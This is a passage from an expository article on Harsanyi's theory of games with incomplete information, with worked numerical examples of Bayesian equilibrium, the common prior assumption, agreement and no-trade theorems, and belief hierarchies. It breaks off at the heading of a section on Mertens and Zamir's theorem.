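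2.5 × 0.8y − 1.5 = 2y − 1.5 for a willing player 1, and

2.5 × (2/3)x − 1.5 = (5/3)x − 1.5 for a willing player 2.

If y is above 0.75, a willing player 1 invests for certain. A willing player 2 then gains 1/6 by investing, so y must be 1. If y is below 0.75, a willing player 1 stays out, and so does a willing player 2. If y is exactly 0.75, player 2 must be indifferent, which requires x = 0.9. The game has these three equilibria and no others:

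| Equilibrium | Willing player 1 invests with probability | Willing player 2 invests with probability | Interim payoffs of the willing types | Ex ante payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both willing types invest** | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 1/6 | 0.25 and 0.1 |
| **Nobody invests** | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| **Mixed** | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

It is easy to check the first equilibrium at both moments. At the interim stage, a willing player 1 gets 0.5 by investing and a willing player 2 gets 1/6, while staying out would give either of them 0. The unwilling types get 0 and would lose 1 by investing. For the ex ante check, one compares all four full strategies on the assumption that the other player invests only if willing:

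| Strategy | Player 1's ex ante payoff | Player 2's ex ante payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Always invest** | −0.25 | −0.3 |
| **Invest only if willing** | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| **Invest only if unwilling** | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| **Never invest** | 0 | 0 |

Investing only if willing is best for both players. The figures also follow from the prior. Both players are willing with probability 0.4, and player 1 alone is willing with probability 0.1, so player 1's expected payoff is 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1.5) = 0.25.

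The mixed equilibrium illustrates why the ex ante and interim calculations agree. Before learning their type, player 1 expects y − 0.75 from investing only if willing. This is the willing type's interim payoff of 2y − 1.5 multiplied by 0.5, the probability of being willing. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the payoff's sign, so player 1 is indifferent at y = 0.75 in both calculations.

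The example also shows that a type can affect a player's choice even when that player knows it is absent. Suppose the prior gives probability 0.3 instead of 0.2 to player 2 alone being willing, and 0.2 instead of 0.3 to neither being willing. Only the row for an unwilling player 1 has changed. A willing player 1 knows that this row was not drawn, and still thinks player 2 is willing with probability 0.8. But a willing player 2 now thinks player 1 is willing with probability 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57, which is below 0.6, so player 2 stays out. A willing player 1 can predict this and stays out too, so the only equilibrium is now the one in which nobody invests.

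### Types with probability zero

Suppose player 1 has a third possible type, "eager", who gains 1 from investing no matter what player 2 does. Suppose also that every type of player 2 is certain that player 1 is not eager. Any common prior must then give the eager type probability zero, although player 1 may in fact be eager.

The eager type has a weight of zero in player 1's ex ante payoff, so staying out lowers that type's payoff by 1 but lowers the ex ante payoff by 0 × 1 = 0. A strategy in which the eager type stays out can therefore be part of a Nash equilibrium of the transformed game, but not of a Bayesian equilibrium, because the eager type is not choosing a best response. For this reason, Manea states that with a common prior, every Bayesian equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the ex ante game, and that the two sets of equilibria are the same if every type has positive probability.

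Such a type's beliefs raise a further problem. Conditioning on an event of probability zero means dividing zero by zero. Harsanyi pointed out that the formula still makes sense if one multiplies instead of dividing:

R*(cᵢ, c₋ᵢ) = Rᵢ(c₋ᵢ | cᵢ) × R*(cᵢ).

For the eager type, both sides are zero whatever it believes, so the prior is compatible with any beliefs that type might hold. An analyst who needs the type's beliefs has to take them from the original game.

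With finitely many types, one can leave out those with probability zero, as Peck does. The other players' choices don't change, because none of them expected to meet such a type. But the smaller model makes no prediction for a player 1 who really is eager.

With a continuum of types, we can't leave out the types that have probability zero, because every type does. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and no one can do better than to bid what the object is worth to them. Suppose there are two bidders, whose values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Bidder 2 always bids truthfully, and bidder 1 does too, except that they bid 2 when the object is worth exactly 0.5 to them. With that value, bidder 1 always wins and pays 0.5 on average, so their expected profit is 0, whereas a truthful bid would have given them 1/8. But that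 value has probability zero, so bidder 1's ex ante payoff doesn't fall, and their bidding rule is still part of an equilibrium of the ex ante game.

Manea calls such equilibria "spurious" and cites them as the reason to prefer the interim definition. They rarely matter for predicting average prices, since they differ from sensible equilibria with probability zero, but they do matter if the model is meant to describe a particular bidder. That bidder knows what the object is worth and has no reason to bid badly just because that value was improbable. The interim definition also makes sense without a common prior.

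### Existence in the finite case

A finite game with incomplete information always has a Bayesian equilibrium if players may randomize. This follows directly from Nash's theorem, because finitely many actions and types give each player finitely many full strategies in the transformed game.

This equilibrium may require a player to randomize over full strategies, while the original game needs separate instructions for each type. In the mixed equilibrium of the investment game, for example, player 1 chooses "invest only if willing" with probability 0.9 and "never invest" with probability 0.1. Player 1 gets the same result by waiting to learn their type and, if willing, investing with probability 0.9. Harsanyi justified this conversion in general with a 1953 theorem by the mathematician Harold Kuhn, which applies because players in the transformed game never forget what they have learned.

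The proof is shorter in the Selten game, which has a separate player for each type. Applied to the K players, Nash's theorem directly gives every type an action or a probability for each action. To include types with probability zero, the analyst uses their interim payoffs without multiplying them by the probability of selection. The argument does not require a common prior either.

Economists often let firms choose any price or quantity within a range, which gives them infinitely many actions. Manea states a theorem for such games with finitely many types. If each player's set of actions is closed, bounded and convex, such as all prices from 0 to 10, and payoffs are continuous and concave in the player's own action, there is an equilibrium in which no type randomizes. The set of payoff parameters must also be compact, which it always is if it is finite.

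Concavity means, roughly, that each extra unit adds no more than the one before. In games with complete information, it is enough for a player's payoff to have at most one peak, which is a weaker condition. That is not enough here because a player of a given type averages payoffs over the other players' possible types. If a firm's profit peaks at a price of 3 against a low-cost rival and at 8 against a high-cost rival, the average of the two curves may have two peaks. A tiny change in the rival's strategy could then make the best price jump from one peak to the other, and the usual proof would fail. Concavity avoids this problem because averages of concave curves are concave. If there are infinitely many types, an equilibrium may not exist.

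### When types expect different things

The proof held the other players' strategies fixed while comparing player i's actions. This is harmless in equilibrium, because all of a player's types expect the same strategies from the others. Holding them fixed matters in weaker theories, where players are rational and expect others to be rational but may disagree about what the others will do.

An example from Manea makes the difference clear. There are two equally likely states, A and B. Player 1 knows the state and chooses Up or Down, while player 2 does not know it and chooses Left or Right. With 0.1 for a small positive number that Manea leaves unspecified, the payoffs are as follows, player 1's first:

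| | Player 2: Left | Player 2: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up in state A** | 1, 0.1 | −2, 0 |
| **Up in state B** | −2, 0.1 | 1, 0 |
| **Down in either state** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Suppose player 1 chooses a full strategy before learning the state. Playing Up in both states gives player 1 an average of −0.5 whatever player 2 does, so player 1 will not choose it. Player 2 can work this out and expects player 1 to play Down in at least one state. Player 2 then averages at least 0.5 from Right and at most 0.05 from Left, so player 2 chooses Right. Player 1 responds with Down in state A and Up in state B, so rational reasoning alone leads to a single prediction.

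At the interim stage, the same reasoning rules out no action, because every action is a best response to some expectation that is itself reasonable. Player 1 knows the state and may choose Up in both, expecting Left in state A and Right in state B. If player 2 expects Up in both states, Left is the better reply.

The example has only one Bayesian equilibrium, which is the ex ante prediction, so Harsanyi's theorem still holds. But the theorem covers only equilibria. An analyst who does not assume equilibrium has to decide whether player 1 formed a single expectation about player 2 before learning the state. Manea considers the ex ante version appropriate only if there really was a stage before player 1 learned the state.

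### Delayed commitment in bargaining

Von Neumann and Morgenstern held that players can safely consider only the normal form when choosing strategies. The theorem partly supports this view, since the normal form of the transformed game is a reliable guide to Bayesian equilibria. Harsanyi warned, however, that other solution concepts may give counterintuitive results when applied uncritically to the normal form. In Part II he showed this with a numerical example, the transformed version of a two-person cooperative game. Each player has two possible types and makes a payoff demand, and the gross payoff from the agreement can differ from the net payoff.

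Here is a bargaining problem along these lines, with invented numbers. Two business partners will receive $120 if they agree on how to divide it, and nothing otherwise. Each partner is either in debt or free of debt, with equal probability and independently of the other. Each knows whether they are in debt themselves, but not whether the other is. A partner in debt must give creditors three quarters of their share. Each partner's payoff is the amount they keep.

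One possible agreement is to split the money equally in every case. Another gives the whole $120 to the debt-free partner if exactly one of them is in debt, and otherwise splits it equally.

| Agreement | Payoff if debt-free | Payoff if in debt | Ex ante payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always split equally** | 60 | 15 | 37.5 |
| **Favor a debt-free partner** | 90 | 7.5 | 48.75 |

Before learning whether they are in debt, both partners prefer the second agreement because less money goes to creditors. It gives them the largest possible total and treats them alike, so Nash's bargaining theory selects it when applied to the normal form.

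But the partners already know their situations when they negotiate. A partner in debt expects 7.5 from the second agreement and 15 from an equal split, and so has good reason to refuse the second agreement. If both signed it anyway and the division depended on what they reported, a partner in debt would gain by claiming to have none. If the other partner reported honestly, the false claim would bring in $60 or $120 with equal probability, or $90 on average, and the partner who lied would keep $22.50 of that.

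Harsanyi attributed the trouble to the timing of commitment. The normal form describes a game with "immediate commitment", in which players commit before they learn their types. Games with incomplete information have "delayed commitment", because players already know their types when they can first commit. In an equilibrium each type's choice is separate, so the delay makes no difference. But an agreement can trade a loss for one type against a gain for another, and players accept such a trade only while they don't know which type they will be.

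Harsanyi therefore based his second postulate on the semi-normal form, which keeps the payoffs of 90 and 7.5 separate, whereas the normal form shows only their average of 48.75. His objection no longer applies if the lottery is real and the players can sign a contract before it takes place. For example, if the two partners agreed on the division when they founded the firm, before either could have had debts, the second agreement would be a sensible prediction.

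### Exploiting an opponent's mistaken beliefs

In Part II, Harsanyi also used a numerical example to analyze how a player can exploit an opponent's mistaken beliefs. His framework suits this problem because a player's type includes the player's beliefs, correct or not. A player who knows the opponent's type can predict what the opponent will do and respond to it.

A card game, again with invented numbers, illustrates this. Two players each put $1 into the pot. Player 1 draws a card, either high or low, and looks at it. Player 1 can then fold and lose the dollar, or bet another dollar. If player 1 bets, player 2 can fold and lose $1, or call by matching the bet. After a call, player 1 wins $2 with a high card and loses $2 with a low one.

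Half of the cards are high. If both players know this, player 1 always bets with a high card and bets with a low card one time in three, while player 2 calls two times in three. A bet then comes from a high card with probability 3/4, so player 2 expects to lose $1 whether they call or fold. With a low card, player 1 also expects to lose $1 whether they bet or fold. With a high card, player 1 expects to win (1/3) × 1 + (2/3) × 2 = 5/3 dollars. On average, player 1 therefore gains ½ × 5/3 − ½ × 1 = 1/3 of a dollar per deal.

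Now suppose that player 2 mistakenly believes 80% of the cards are high, and thinks player 1 believes this too. If player 1 bets on every card, player 2 expects to lose 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = $1.20 by calling, so folding is better. If player 1 bet less often with a low card, a bet would be even stronger evidence of a high one. So player 2 always folds. If player 1 knows about the mistake, player 1 can bet on every card and win $1 each time.

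The analyst finds this equilibrium by using a prior in which 80% of the cards are high, although the real figure is 50%. The theorem applies because that prior reproduces both players' beliefs at the moment they choose. Player 2's estimate is 80%, and player 1 has seen the card. If the deck really were 80% high, player 2 would also lose $1 per deal and could not avoid it. With the actual deck, player 2's mistaken estimate accounts for two thirds of that loss.

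## The common prior: when it exists and whether to assume it

Harsanyi's theorem requires a prior that reproduces the beliefs of every type. Players can have a common prior even when they are badly mistaken, as in the card game, where player 2 thought 80% of the cards were high. A common prior fails to exist only if the beliefs of different types are incompatible. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*, Harsanyi called games with a common prior "consistent" and the others "inconsistent".

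### Testing a set of beliefs

In the investment game, a willing player 1 thinks that player 2 is willing with probability 0.8 and unwilling with probability 0.2. Any prior that produces this belief must make r₁₂ a quarter of r₁₁. Each of the other types fixes a ratio in the same way:

| Type | Probabilities that the other is willing and unwilling | Ratio in the prior |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1, willing** | 0.8 and 0.2 | r₁₂ / r₁₁ = 1/4 |
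| **Player 2, unwilling** | 1/4 and 3/4 | r₂₂ / r₁₂ = 3 |
| **Player 1, unwilling** | 0.4 and 0.6 | r₂₁ / r₂₂ = 2/3 |
| **Player 2, willing** | 2/3 and 1/3 | r₁₁ / r₂₁ = 2 |

These ratios lead from r₁₁ through r₁₂, r₂₂ and r₂₁ back to r₁₁, so their product has to be 1. It is:

1/4 × 3 × 2/3 × 2 = 1.

The ratios also give the prior. If we set r₁₁ to 1, then r₁₂ is 1/4, r₂₂ is 3/4 and r₂₁ is 1/2. These four numbers add up to 2.5, and dividing each by 2.5 gives 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, as in the original table.

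If a willing player 2 instead thinks player 1 is willing with probability 1/2 rather than 2/3, the last ratio falls from 2 to 1, and the product falls to 1/2. In any prior, r₁₁ would then have to equal half of itself, so it would be zero. The other three entries would then be zero too, so no prior exists.

Rodrigues-Neto (2009), in *From posteriors to priors via cycles*, proved that, in general, a common prior exists if and only if an equation of this kind holds for every cycle. Large models have many cycles, but Hellwig (2013), in an addendum of the same title, showed that checking cycles of four steps or fewer is enough if any type of one player can occur together with any type of another.

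Beliefs chosen freely are almost never consistent with a common prior. If two players have two types each, their beliefs consist of four numbers, one for each type, while a prior over the four type profiles has only three free entries. The beliefs must therefore satisfy one equation to be consistent. With ten types each, they must satisfy 81. In two-player games, beliefs are always consistent if neither player's belief about the other depends on their own type, because multiplying the two beliefs together gives a prior.

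### Theorem III and component games

One entry of the prior determines every other entry linked to it by a chain of ratios. This is why a consistent game has what Harsanyi calls an "essentially unique" prior (his Theorem III). The word "essentially" is needed because some games split into separate parts that no chain of ratios links.

Suppose the joint project is either a bridge or a mine, and both investors know which. Each player now has four types, such as "willing, bridge". A bridge type assigns probability zero to every mine type, so no chain of ratios connects the two projects. A prior can therefore give the bridge any total probability w and the mine the rest. If the beliefs about the bridge are those of the original investment game, a willing player 1 divides 0.4w by 0.5w and gets 0.8 whatever w is.

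Harsanyi called such a game decomposable and treated the bridge and the mine as separate component games. Each component has only one prior. The odds between the components are undetermined, but the investors don't need them because they already know which project they face.

Samet (1996), in *Common Priors and Markov Chains*, states the result in modern terms. He divides the possible states into the smallest sets that can be common knowledge, and shows that each set has at most one common prior. Every common prior for the whole model is a weighted average of these. An analyst who checks only whether the whole model has a common prior can therefore miss inconsistent beliefs within one of the sets. If the beliefs about the bridge are consistent and those about the mine are not, the whole model still has a common prior, with w equal to 1. That prior gives the mine probability zero, so it is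 no use to two people considering investing in a mine.

Theorem III goes from beliefs to the prior. Conditioning goes from the prior to beliefs. It determines each type's beliefs when there are finitely many types, all with positive probability, but may not when there is a continuum of types. In an example from *A Note on Common Prior* (Pintér, 2005), the two players' types are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This prior fits the natural case in which every type of player 1 considers all types of player 2 equally likely. It also fits if one particular type of player 1 is instead certain that player 2 has one particular type, because that exceptional type has probability zero. Pintér concludes that the analyst has to specify each type's beliefs separately.

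### Equilibrium in inconsistent games

In the altered investment game, a willing player 2 believes player 1 will invest with probability at most 1/2. Investing is optimal only if that probability is at least 0.6, so player 2 stays out. A willing player 1 foresees this and stays out too. The altered game therefore has neither the equilibrium in which both willing types invest nor the mixed equilibrium.

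Pessimism caused this, not the inconsistency by itself. If a willing player 2 instead assigned probability 0.9 to player 1 being willing, the product around the cycle would be 4.5, so there would still be no common prior. But both willing types could invest in equilibrium, with interim payoffs of 0.5 and 0.75.

These calculations don't use a prior. Neither do the interim definition of equilibrium, the Selten game or the existence proof for finite games, so all three carry over to inconsistent games. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (Kojevnikov and Song, 2025) extends the existence result to a general class of larger games.

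The analyst no longer has a single lottery. The two players' ex ante payoffs are now calculated from different odds, and an observer has no distribution that both players accept from which to calculate how often both will invest.

Part III advised analysts to use a consistent model unless they had special reasons not to. Harsanyi also warned of "spurious inconsistencies", which can arise because the analyst has left some private information out of the types. Suppose that, in the original game, an unfavorable report about player 1 reaches a willing player 2 with probability 1/4 if player 1 is willing and 1/2 if not. A willing player 2 who has read it lowers the estimate from 2/3 to 1/2, because

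(0.4 × 1/4) / (0.4 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/2) = 1/2.

A willing player 2 who has not read the report raises the estimate to 3/4. An analyst who did not know about the report would see only the estimate of 1/2 and find no common prior. Adding the report to player 2's type restores a common prior and leaves player 1's estimates of 0.8 and 0.4 unchanged.

### Should differences in belief come from information?

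This repair works only if the disagreement comes from private information. Harsanyi and Aumann thought that rational players should assign different probabilities only because their information differs. This position is known as the common prior assumption or the Harsanyi doctrine, and its main defense is Aumann (1987), *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. It implies that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing about probabilities.

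Economists readily accept that utilities differ from person to person, so Aumann had to explain why probabilities should not. He argued that utilities express tastes, and nobody can sensibly ask an expert what their tastes should be. But people do ask experts for probabilities, strive for unbiased estimates, and criticize one another for wishful thinking. A common prior is also practical, he added, because every difference in probabilities then reflects a difference in information, so an economist can study the effects of information alone.

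Aumann also showed how little a theory may predict without the assumption. In this game, the column player pays the row player the amount shown:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Center** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Top guarantees the row player at least 1, and Left guarantees that the column player loses no more than 1. With a common prior, and common knowledge that both are rational, they must play Top and Left. But suppose that the row player always chooses Center or Bottom and the column player always chooses Middle or Right. Whichever of these actions they choose, the row player believes that the row player's payoff will be 9 with probability 2/3, while the column player believes that it will be −9 with probability 2/3. Each then expects to win 3, more than the 2 they would get by switching to Top or Left, even though the game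 is zero-sum.

For Aumann, such an outcome hides the conflict of interests that game theory is supposed to analyze. The example is a good argument that the assumption is useful, but it cannot show that real players share a prior, since two overconfident poker players may well both expect to win.

### Agreement and trade

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) proves a surprising consequence of the common prior assumption. If two people have the same prior, and the probabilities they now assign to an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

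The proof is short. Let C be the smallest event that is common knowledge. It consists of whole information sets of player 1, meaning groups of states that player 1 cannot tell apart, and also of whole information sets of player 2. Suppose it is common knowledge that player 1 assigns probability a to A, and player 2 assigns b. Then A makes up a share a of the prior probability of each of player 1's information sets in C. Adding over these sets gives

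P(A and C) = a × P(C).

Adding over player 2's information sets gives P(A and C) = b × P(C). So a equals b.

Gul's example of two gamblers shows a disagreement that the theorem permits. The number on the die is 2. Gambler 1 knows that it is even and puts the probability of High at 2/3, while gambler 2 knows that it is prime and puts it at 1/3. They can disagree because neither knows the other's estimate. If both announce their estimates, gambler 1 can infer that the number is prime and gambler 2 that it is even. Both then conclude that it is 2 and assign High a probability of zero.

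An observer can also learn from conversations of this kind that there is no common prior. *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors* (Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet, 2022) gives a criterion for this that uses only the record of what two people told each other about the probability of an event, without any information about what either of them privately knew.

The same addition rules out some bets. Suppose it were common knowledge that both players expect to gain from a bet in which one pays the other. Player 1's average winnings in C would be positive when added over player 1's information sets and negative when added over player 2's. With a common prior, these are the same average, so no such bet exists. In 1982 Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey applied this reasoning to markets. If traders have already made all mutually beneficial exchanges, the arrival of private information gives them no reason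 to trade again, because a buyer has reason to refuse a share that someone is selling because of what they know.

People still appear to speculate. *Events Concerning Knowledge* observes that economists who write about speculation usually begin with the no-trade result and then "spoil" the standard model in some respect to escape it. One way is to drop the common prior, as *Data as Commodity* (2025) does in a model of the price of information. With a common prior, the least-informed players would expect those with more data to exploit them, and would take this into account before joining. In the model, they believe the game is fair.

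### Objections from subjective probability

In 1982 Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey objected to how game theorists restricted players' beliefs. They held that a Bayesian player should form probabilities about an opponent's choices from the available evidence and then maximize expected payoff. Such a player needs neither an equilibrium nor a prior that others share. Harsanyi replied that this leaves out game theory's distinctive problem, which is what to expect from an opponent who is also rational and is reasoning about you. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Games*, describe Kadane and Larkey's complaint as being about a schism between game theory and subjective probability.

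Nau (1992), in *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information*, proposed a reconciliation based on betting. The statistician Bruno de Finetti had justified the laws of probability by showing that anyone whose bets violate them will accept a combination of bets that loses for certain. Nau applied the same test to the players as a group. They reveal their probabilities and utilities by accepting gambles, and an outsider must not be able to make a certain profit from them. A common prior then follows without any claim that there was a lottery, but Nau had to weaken the Nash equilibrium requirement that players randomize independently.

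Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, used the agreement theorem to argue against the assumption. People with a common prior cannot publicly disagree, but apparently rational people do so all the time, so he concluded that a theory with a common prior will miss something important about the world. This is a strong objection to the assumption as a description of people. It is a weaker objection to Aumann's view of what fully rational people would do, because his theorem also requires everyone to process information correctly and to take for granted that the others do too.

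Someone who defends different priors also has to explain where they came from. Suppose two sisters disagree about a business venture because an accident at birth made one an optimist and the other a pessimist. If both accept that the accident had nothing to do with the venture's prospects, it is hard to see why either should trust her own temperament. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) formalizes this idea and concludes that Bayesians can hold different priors only if they also disagree, to some extent, about how those priors came about. People can therefore still disagree if each thinks their own outlook has a better origin.

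Gul raised a more radical objection, questioning whether the assumption means anything. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), he distinguished two readings of Aumann's model. In the first, the states are a notation for what the players believe now, including their beliefs about one another. In that case there was no time before they learned their types, so it makes no sense to ask what they believed then. In the second, the players started from a prior stage, but Gul called this reading "distinctively non-Bayesian", partly because players would need beliefs about their own future actions. Dekel and Gul (1997), in *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, likewise argue that the reasons for treating a model as common knowledge do not justify giving the players a prior over its states.

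Aumann replied that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs. This restates the principle, but two firms that have always known their own costs never had the same information. To answer Gul, one has to explain what a common prior means for players who have only their present beliefs.

### A common prior without a prior stage

Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, shows geometrically when a common prior exists, with a proof of a few lines. Player 1's possible priors are the weighted averages of the beliefs of player 1's types. In the investment game, these averages form a line segment whose endpoints are the beliefs of the willing type and the unwilling type. Player 2's priors form another segment, and a common prior is a point that lies on both. If the segments do not meet, a plane separates them, and its coefficients can serve as the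 payments in a bet.

So a finite model has a common prior if and only if there is no bet that every type of every player expects to win. Stephen Morris and Yossi Feinberg had reached this result independently, and Feinberg's version also covers compact infinite type spaces. Here is a bet that every type expects to win in the altered investment game, where a willing player 2 assigns probability 1/2 to player 1 being willing. The players settle the bet after their types become public.

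| | Player 2 willing | Player 2 unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 willing** | Player 2 pays $9 | Player 1 pays $31 |
| **Player 1 unwilling** | Player 1 pays $11 | Player 2 pays $9 |

A willing player 1 expects to gain 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 31 = $1, and an unwilling one expects to gain 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11 = $1. A willing player 2 expects to gain ½ × 11 − ½ × 9 = $1, and an unwilling one expects to gain ¼ × 31 − ¾ × 9 = $1. With the original belief of 2/3, a willing player 2 would expect to lose $2.33 and would refuse.

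A broker could also organize this bet and charge each player 50 cents. Both would still expect to gain, and the broker would earn a dollar for certain. Lehrer and Samet (2014), in *Belief consistency and trade consistency*, show that such a scheme is possible exactly when some bet attracts every type. Nau's condition rules out this kind of exploitation.

Samet's earlier paper offers another test that uses only present beliefs. It can be illustrated with the event that both investors are willing. With the original beliefs, player 1 gives this event probability 0.8 if willing and zero if not. Player 2's expectation of player 1's estimate is then about 0.53 if player 2 is willing and 0.2 if not. Player 1's expectation of that number is about 0.47 if player 1 is willing and 0.33 if not. As the players continue to estimate each other's estimates, the numbers approach 0.4, the event's probability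 under the common prior. The limit is the same if player 2 starts. With the altered beliefs, the numbers approach 0.31 if player 1 starts and 0.28 if player 2 does. Samet proved that a common prior exists exactly when, for every event or quantity, the limit doesn't depend on which player starts. In a decomposable game, his theorem applies to each component separately.

In *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information*, Bonanno and Nehring (1996) use this approach to answer Gul with his own example. Person 1 knows whether it is raining. Person 2 doesn't, and puts the probability of rain at either 0.4 or 0.5. Person 1 considers these estimates equally likely. All this is common knowledge. No common prior exists, but Aumann's theorem can't be used to show this, because there is no uncertain event to which both people assign a commonly known probability.

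They do disagree openly about the value of a suitable asset. Scaling up Bonanno and Nehring's numbers, suppose that it pays these amounts:

| | Person 2's estimate is 0.4 | Person 2's estimate is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rain** | $0 | $22 |
| **No rain** | $20 | $2 |

Person 1 values it at $11 in either weather, since 0 and 22 average 11, and so do 20 and 2. Person 2 values it at 0.6 × 20 = $12 with the lower estimate and at ½ × 22 + ½ × 2 = $12 with the higher one. Both valuations are common knowledge. Both people expect to gain if person 1 sells the asset to person 2 for $11.50.

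This gives the common prior a meaning that doesn't depend on an earlier stage, namely that the two people don't knowingly disagree about any aspect of their beliefs. Bonanno and Nehring point out that two people can pass this test even if one of them is wrong about the facts and wrongly thinks the other shares the mistake. Results such as Aumann's on rational play also require assuming that nobody is mistaken and that everybody believes this, believes that others believe it, and so on. Bonanno and Nehring doubt whether the corresponding condition for three or more people is as natural.

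Feinberg found models with a countably infinite number of states that have no common prior, even though there is no bet with bounded stakes that every type expects to gain from. Lehrer and Samet explain that in some of these models, the players' sets of possible priors are arbitrarily close but do not intersect. If the stakes are unbounded, infinite models can have bets that every type expects to gain from even when there is a common prior.

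The betting results answer Gul's question about what the common prior means, but whether an economist should assume one depends on the application. The assumption is reasonable for bidders who have studied the same records of past auctions, and doubtful for investors in a new technology with no track record. The choice also depends on how heavily a conclusion relies on the prior, because some mechanisms work only if their designer knows the prior and can exploit it.

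An economist who drops the assumption can still make some predictions. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the claim that "anything can happen" once priors differ, and the proof of the agreement theorem suggests why. Suppose two people's priors, conditional on the event C, give A probabilities of 0.50 and 0.53. The same addition as before shows that if their present estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must also be 0.50 and 0.53. A small difference between these priors therefore allows only a small disagreement between estimates that are common knowledge.

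## Belief hierarchies and the universal type space, 1979 to 1998

Each of Harsanyi's types has beliefs of every order, but he did not prove that every possible sequence of beliefs belongs to some type. If some sequences belonged to no type, an analyst who used types would unintentionally rule them out. Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, distinguish two ways of describing what a player believes. An explicit description, called a belief hierarchy, lists the beliefs order by order. The list is infinite, but writing it requires specifying only the possible payoffs. An implicit description gives a type's probabilities for the other players' types. It is short, but it depends on the analyst's choice of type space, and a larger space might contain types that this one lacks. Between 1979 and 1998, theorists worked out when the two descriptions are equivalent.

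### From a type to its hierarchy

In the investment game, a willing player 1 has the first-order belief that player 2 is willing with probability 0.8. To find the second-order belief, the analyst replaces each type of player 2 with its payoff type and its own first-order belief:

| Player 2's payoff type | Player 2's probability that player 1 is willing | Probability that a willing player 1 gives this combination |
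|---|---|---|
| **Willing** | 2/3 | 0.8 |
| **Unwilling** | 1/4 | 0.2 |

The second-order belief is the joint distribution over both columns. Harsanyi's second-order expectation covered only player 2's estimates, and Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, explains why this is not enough. Suppose player 1 still gives probability 0.8 to player 2 being willing, and 0.8 to player 2's estimate being 2/3, but only 0.6 to both together. A willing player 2 whose estimate is 1/4 stays out. Player 1 therefore gives probability at most 0.6 to player 2 investing, and a willing player 1 can expect at most 0 from investing, compared with 0.5 before. The separate probabilities have not changed, so the two cases differ only in the joint distribution.

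The same method gives player 1's third-order belief. Player 1 gives probability 0.8 to a willing player 2, who gives probability 2/3 to a willing player 1 with an estimate of 0.8 and 1/3 to an unwilling one with an estimate of 0.4. Player 1 gives probability 0.2 to an unwilling player 2, who gives those two combinations probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. In *Structure-preserving transformations of epistemic models*, Bach and Perea (2023) state the general rule for finite models, which is that the probability of a description of the other player is the sum of the probabilities of all the types that fit it.

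Different types of a player can have the same belief hierarchy. Suppose both investors see the same coin toss, which has no effect on the project. Each now has four types, such as "willing, heads". Player 1 is certain that player 2 saw the same result, so player 1's "willing, heads" and "willing, tails" types have different beliefs about player 2's type. But both types think player 2 is willing with probability 0.8, both have the second-order belief in the table, and their beliefs also match at every higher order. Two types of a player are redundant if they have the same payoff information and the same belief hierarchy. Redundant types can still affect play, since the investors might use the coin to coordinate.

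Redundancy also matters when converting between type models and the models with states and information sets that Aumann used for his agreement theorem. Bach and Perea show that one can convert either kind into the other without changing any belief hierarchy or losing a common prior. Converting back recovers the original model, up to relabeling, only if the original contains nothing superfluous.

### Building hierarchies without types

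To go in the other direction, one has to start without any types. Let S be the set of facts that a player is uncertain about. In the investment game, these are the other player's two possible payoff types. If Δ(X) stands for the set of all probability distributions over X, the things that a player can have beliefs about grow level by level:

X₀ = S,

X₁ = X₀ × Δ(X₀),

X₂ = X₁ × Δ(X₁), and so on.

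A player's first-order belief is a distribution over X₀, and an element of X₁ combines a payoff type with a first-order belief. The second-order belief is a distribution over X₁, and an element of X₂ also includes a second-order belief. A hierarchy (μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, …) contains one such distribution for every order.

Even with two payoff types, these spaces quickly become very large. A first-order belief is a number between 0 and 1, so X₁ consists of two line segments. A second-order belief can be any probability distribution over those segments, which in general can't be described by a finite list of numbers.

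Most of these hierarchies make no sense, because nothing so far requires their parts to be consistent. A coherent hierarchy satisfies two conditions. First, higher-order beliefs must agree with lower-order ones. In the table above, summing over player 2's estimates gives probabilities of 0.8 for willing and 0.2 for unwilling, which match player 1's first-order belief. A hierarchy would be incoherent if its first-order belief gave "willing" a probability of 0.8 but its second-order belief gave it a total of 0.5. A player with those beliefs might want to invest on the basis of one and stay out on the basis of the other, and, as Siniscalchi observes, it is unclear which belief one should use to judge whether the player is rational.

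Second, players must be certain of their own beliefs. A willing player 1 whose estimate is 0.8 can't think there is an even chance that the estimate is really 0.6. The levels above satisfy this condition automatically because they include only beliefs about the other player. It becomes a separate requirement in models where players have beliefs about the whole situation, including themselves. Both conditions must also hold for every hierarchy that a player thinks the other might have, and for every hierarchy that the other might consider in turn.

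Any type in any type space has a coherent hierarchy, because all its beliefs come from a single probability distribution. The difficult question is whether every coherent hierarchy belongs to a type.

### Mertens and Zamir's theorem

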